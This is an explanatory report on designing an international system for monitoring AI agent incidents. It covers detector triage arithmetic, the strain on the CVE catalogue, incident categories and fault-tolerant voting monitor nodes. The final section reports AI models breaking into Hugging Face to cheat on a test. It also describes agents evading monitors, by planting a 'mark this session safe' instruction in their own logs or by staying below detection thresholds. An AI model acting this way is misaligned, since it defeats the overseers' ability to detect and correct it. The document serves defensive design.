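No public register of agents exists. The market research firm IDC forecast 1.3 billion of them by 2028, in a study sponsored by Microsoft, which sells agents. Counting agents would also miss some of the risk. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can come from interactions between different organisations' agents, which no single organisation controls. A company can monitor its own agents, and companies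 that share a platform can agree on rules for it, but nobody is in charge of how agents interact on the open internet.

Recorded incidents are few by comparison. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Its count comes from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports and so could not have included something like the Medicare breach until OpenAI admitted it. The true number is certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much.

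### Ten dangerous sessions in a million

Suppose developers in the member countries run 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. (A session is one run of an agent, from its instructions to its result.) A detector catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 10 true alarms (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). The chance that any given alarm is real is

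9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

The detector is good, but most of its alarms are false because harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one (a low base rate). If each alarm takes half an hour to check, 1,010 alarms take 63 analysts a full working day, and they find nothing in 99% of them. Analysts in this position soon start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

If harmless and dangerous traffic both grow tenfold, 1% of alarms are still real, but the federation needs 630 analysts. If only the harmless traffic grows tenfold, about 0.1% of alarms are real.

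There are several ways to cut the work. The error rates below are invented, but the trade-offs would be similar with others.

| Method | Sessions for people to read each day | Dangerous sessions among them | Dangerous sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,010 | 9.9 | 1 every ten days |
| Second check that keeps 95% of true alarms and clears 99% of false ones | 19 | 9.4 | 6 every ten days |
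| Higher threshold that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 108 | 8 | 2 a day |
| Random sample of 1,000 sessions, with no detector | 1,000 | 0.01 | Nearly all |

The second check seems well worth the effort, but only if it uses different evidence from the first, such as the account's history or the addresses the agent contacted. If both checks use the same log, both may wrongly flag a security student's harmless homework. A second check that cleared only half of the false alarms would leave 500 a day.

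A higher threshold is simpler and needs no second system, but it lets through two dangerous sessions a day. These would tend to be sessions in which someone had taken care to look harmless.

Random sampling would turn up only one dangerous session every hundred days, too few for it to work as a way of finding them, but it can reveal kinds of attack that the detector misses. If 1,000 sessions a day involved a new kind of attack that the detector always missed, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them each day. An agent that has learned to stay below the detector's threshold is still as likely to be sampled as any other.

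The best arrangement is probably a sensitive detector, an independent second check and a small random sample. Developers should run these themselves, since the logs contain a lot of personal data, and send the federation only the alarms that the second check confirms. The federation would then receive about 19 alarms a day instead of 1,010. Member bodies would have to audit the samples, because a developer could otherwise set its threshold to suit itself.

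### What happened to the catalogue of software flaws

Computer security has already faced similar growth. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has assigned unique numbers to publicly known software flaws so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE runs the program, and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, pays for it. NIST then "enriches" the records in its National Vulnerability Database by adding details that help people decide what to repair first, such as a severity score and a list of affected products.

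Epoch AI's monthly counts of new records add up to these totals:

| Year | New CVE records |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 |
| 2023 | 28,312 |
| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 |

In February, FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, predicted about 50,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities) for 2026. By the middle of the year the forecast had risen to 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

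AI explains much of the rise in reported software flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws reported by 21 major software makers and open-source projects in July, five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Some of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws. Reporting habits also affect the count. When the Linux project gained the right to number its own flaws in 2024, it began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes. A federation's incident count would jump in the same way whenever a big developer started reporting properly, and journalists would mistake the jump for a wave of accidents.

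NIST was struggling to manage the National Vulnerability Database well before the AI-found flaws arrived. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the problem to a lapsed contract. NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment and knew by July 2022 that it would need a new one. CISA, which had supplied about half of the database's funding, did not renew its support for 2024. The contract lapsed that February, and enrichment nearly stopped. NIST hired a replacement in May, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

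NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have meant processing about 6,200 records a month, and NIST had never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Some of the delay came from NIST's software rather than a lack of staff. CISA had started its own enrichment program in May 2024, but NIST didn't use CISA's work until March 2025 because NIST's software couldn't show who had supplied each detail. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work.

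In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. NIST (2026) explained that it had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. It now gives priority to certain groups, including flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical software. It moved the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". This was a sensible choice, though it cleared the backlog mostly by reclassifying records rather than enriching them. At its 2025 pace, NIST would have needed almost five months to enrich the new records published in November 2026 alone.

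The numbering also nearly stopped for lack of money. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract by 11 months on the day it was due to run out, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. CISA has since promised to keep paying, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the program's board can't see the terms of the new contract. Several other countries have written the CVE system into their laws, and board members want the US government to support the program without leading it, according to The Record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue that other governments would help to pay for and run.

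Numbering kept up with the growth much better than enrichment did because MITRE shared the work. The program lets software makers, security companies and others assign numbers within an agreed area, usually their own products. It had 24 of these numbering authorities in 2016 and more than 400 by its 25th anniversary, with 40 countries taking part (CVE Program). By March 2026 there were 502.

The result is uneven quality. A large and growing share of new records lack an identifier that would let a computer match the flaw to a product, as the software specialist Tom Alrich complained to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. CISA's plan for better records, published in September, doesn't address the missing identifiers. At a July forum on flaws found by AI, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings, according to notes from the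 CVE Program (2026). Companies also said they had found flaws themselves, then received reports of the same flaws from outsiders months later.

The CVE Program is now trying out letting AI companies whose models find many of the flaws assign CVE numbers themselves. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a company must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. It may not number a flaw in the products of a maker that has its own numbering rights. Other makers can choose who numbers flaws in their products, but the AI company may assign a number after 72 hours if nobody else has. The trial lasts six months, after which the program can change or end it.

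### Common categories and triage

A federation should let any accredited developer, hospital group or member body give an incident a number within minutes, before anyone agrees on how serious it is. Victims and independent researchers need this right as much as developers do, since a developer may prefer not to number its own mistakes.

The judging is harder to standardise than it looks. The Commerce Department's inspector general had three specialists rate a sample of software flaws, two to each flaw, using a detailed scoring system that the industry has used for years. The two ratings were identical for 8 flaws out of 69. An AI model was about as inconsistent. Officials in thirty countries are unlikely to do better at rating harm from AI on a scale of one to ten.

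Categories should therefore depend on facts that two strangers would record in the same way. These could work:

| Category | Deciding fact | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Active | An agent is still running outside its owner's control | Phone the developer, the host country and the victims |
| Repeatable | The incident is over, but the method would still work elsewhere | Warn defenders and give the developer the details |
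| Closed | Someone has stopped the agent and removed the cause | Add it to the monthly figures |
| Near miss | The agent did no harm but could have | Store it and look for similar cases |
| Unclear | Nobody can yet tell which of these it is | Treat it as active until a duty officer has checked |

Duty officers use the categories to decide which report to open first. The legal deadlines for reporting are separate. Quick precautions, such as blocking a suspicious address for an hour or cancelling an exposed password, shouldn't wait for a report to be categorised or for a deadline. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw matters than it would take to fix it.

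The form can be short. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents with 29 criteria, of which only seven are compulsory. A federation should add a machine-readable name for the model and its version, to avoid the gap that Alrich described. For a downloaded model, a digital fingerprint of the weights would identify an exact copy but not a retrained one, so the form should also name the original model. Each entry should also show who supplied it, which would have saved NIST months.

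If one agent attacks forty hospitals, the secretariat will receive forty reports. It should link them to a single parent record but keep the originals, because two attackers can look like one at first.

A central team will still fall behind at some point. It should publish the number of unread reports and the age of the oldest, and arrange in advance to borrow analysts from members when either figure passes a limit. NIST's online dashboard gave inaccurate figures for months in 2025, and three-quarters of the security professionals who answered the inspector general's survey said they now relied on the database less. The respondents had already signed an open letter of complaint, so the wider public may be more forgiving.

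### Automated nodes that vote

Since people can't read everything, some designs, such as Kurishita's network of monitoring agents, use software for detection. In a simpler version, each member runs a node, a computer that examines reports or network traffic, and the nodes decide together whether to raise an alarm. Designers then have to work out how many nodes can break down or give false results before the group's decision can no longer be trusted.

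Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport answered this in 1980. In their basic model, every node can send messages to every other, the messages arrive reliably, and the receiver knows who sent them. But the messages carry no signatures, so a node can misreport what another node sent. If f nodes may be faulty or hostile, the rest are guaranteed to agree only if there are at least 3f + 1 nodes.

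Three nodes show why. Node A examines an agent and reports to B and C, who compare notes.

1. Suppose A is hostile. It reports "dangerous" to B and "safe" to C. C then honestly informs B that A said "safe".
2. Now suppose A is honest and reports "dangerous" to both, but C is hostile and falsely informs B that A said "safe".
3. B receives exactly the same messages in both cases. In the second case B ought to believe A, and since B can't tell the cases apart, it has to believe A in the first case too.
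4. By the same reasoning, C has to believe A whenever A reports "safe". So in the first case B settles on "dangerous" and C on "safe", and the two honest nodes disagree.

A fourth node, D, solves the problem. If A is hostile, B, C and D exchange what A sent them, end up with the same three reports and take the majority. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have two true reports against one false one.

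Ten nodes can tolerate three bad ones, because 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, but nine can tolerate only two. A network with one node for each of the UN's 193 members would tolerate 64.

Digital signatures relax the limit because no node can misquote another undetected, but only if messages also arrive on time. If delays are unpredictable, as they are on the internet during an attack, the limit of 3f + 1 returns even with signatures. A group of ten can't wait for all ten answers, since three bad nodes may never reply, so it has to act on seven. Three of those seven could still be false, if the three missing answers are from honest nodes and are only late. The other four would be correct, just enough to outnumber the false ones.

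The theorem guarantees that honest nodes agree with one another, but not that they are right. The guarantee also depends on the number of bad nodes, whatever made them bad, and a federation could easily get that number wrong.

One risk is that a single actor controls many nodes. If anyone can add a node, an attacker can add a hundred under different names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Giving each government one node prevents this. But if four of the ten nodes run on the same company's cloud, one intruder there, or one order from that company's government, can take over all four, which is more than the system can tolerate.

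Identical software does the same damage without an attacker. Suppose each of ten nodes has a 5% chance of misjudging a certain kind of agent. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than three misjudge it is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten run the same model, they all fail together, and the chance rises to 1 in 20. A single prompt that fools the model would also fool every node.

A workable rule for ten nodes is that no more than three may share a government, a cloud company or an AI model, which requires at least four different models. Even different models aren't fully independent, since developers train them on much the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one leaderboard, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A few nodes should therefore use older methods that involve no language model,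 such as fixed rules about which files an agent may open.

The number of votes needed for an alarm should depend on what the alarm does. If ten independent nodes ran the detector from the earlier example and any one of them could raise an alarm, they would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million sessions. Requiring seven votes would eliminate nearly all of them, but an attacker who silenced four nodes could block every alarm. One vote should be enough to bring a case to a person's attention, while disconnecting an agent should require seven votes and a legal order from the country that hosts it.

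### The federation as a target

AI systems under test may also try to break in. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, combining at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI. A federation would hold the questions and answers for the most important tests, so it should keep them on machines that no model under test can reach and watch for scores that improve suspiciously fast.

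An attacker could flood the system more easily than break into it. To hide one dangerous session, they could run 100,000 harmless ones designed to look slightly suspicious, or file thousands of invented incident reports written by a chatbot. The "unclear" category above would be the obvious target. Limits on how many reports an unknown sender can file would help, as long as accredited contacts keep a separate channel.

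A single false report can also do harm. A government could use one against dissidents, or a company could falsely accuse a rival's model of an attack, so the federation should never block anything automatically based on one member's report. An agent could also try to fool monitoring software by adding a line to its own log that tells the model reading it to mark the session as safe, and some models would comply.

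An intruder could do the most damage in the system that sends software updates to the nodes. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Shared updates can also cause widespread damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals. A federation with ten nodes should send each update to two or three of them first and wait a few days. If the update is bad, the other nodes can still outvote the ones that installed it.
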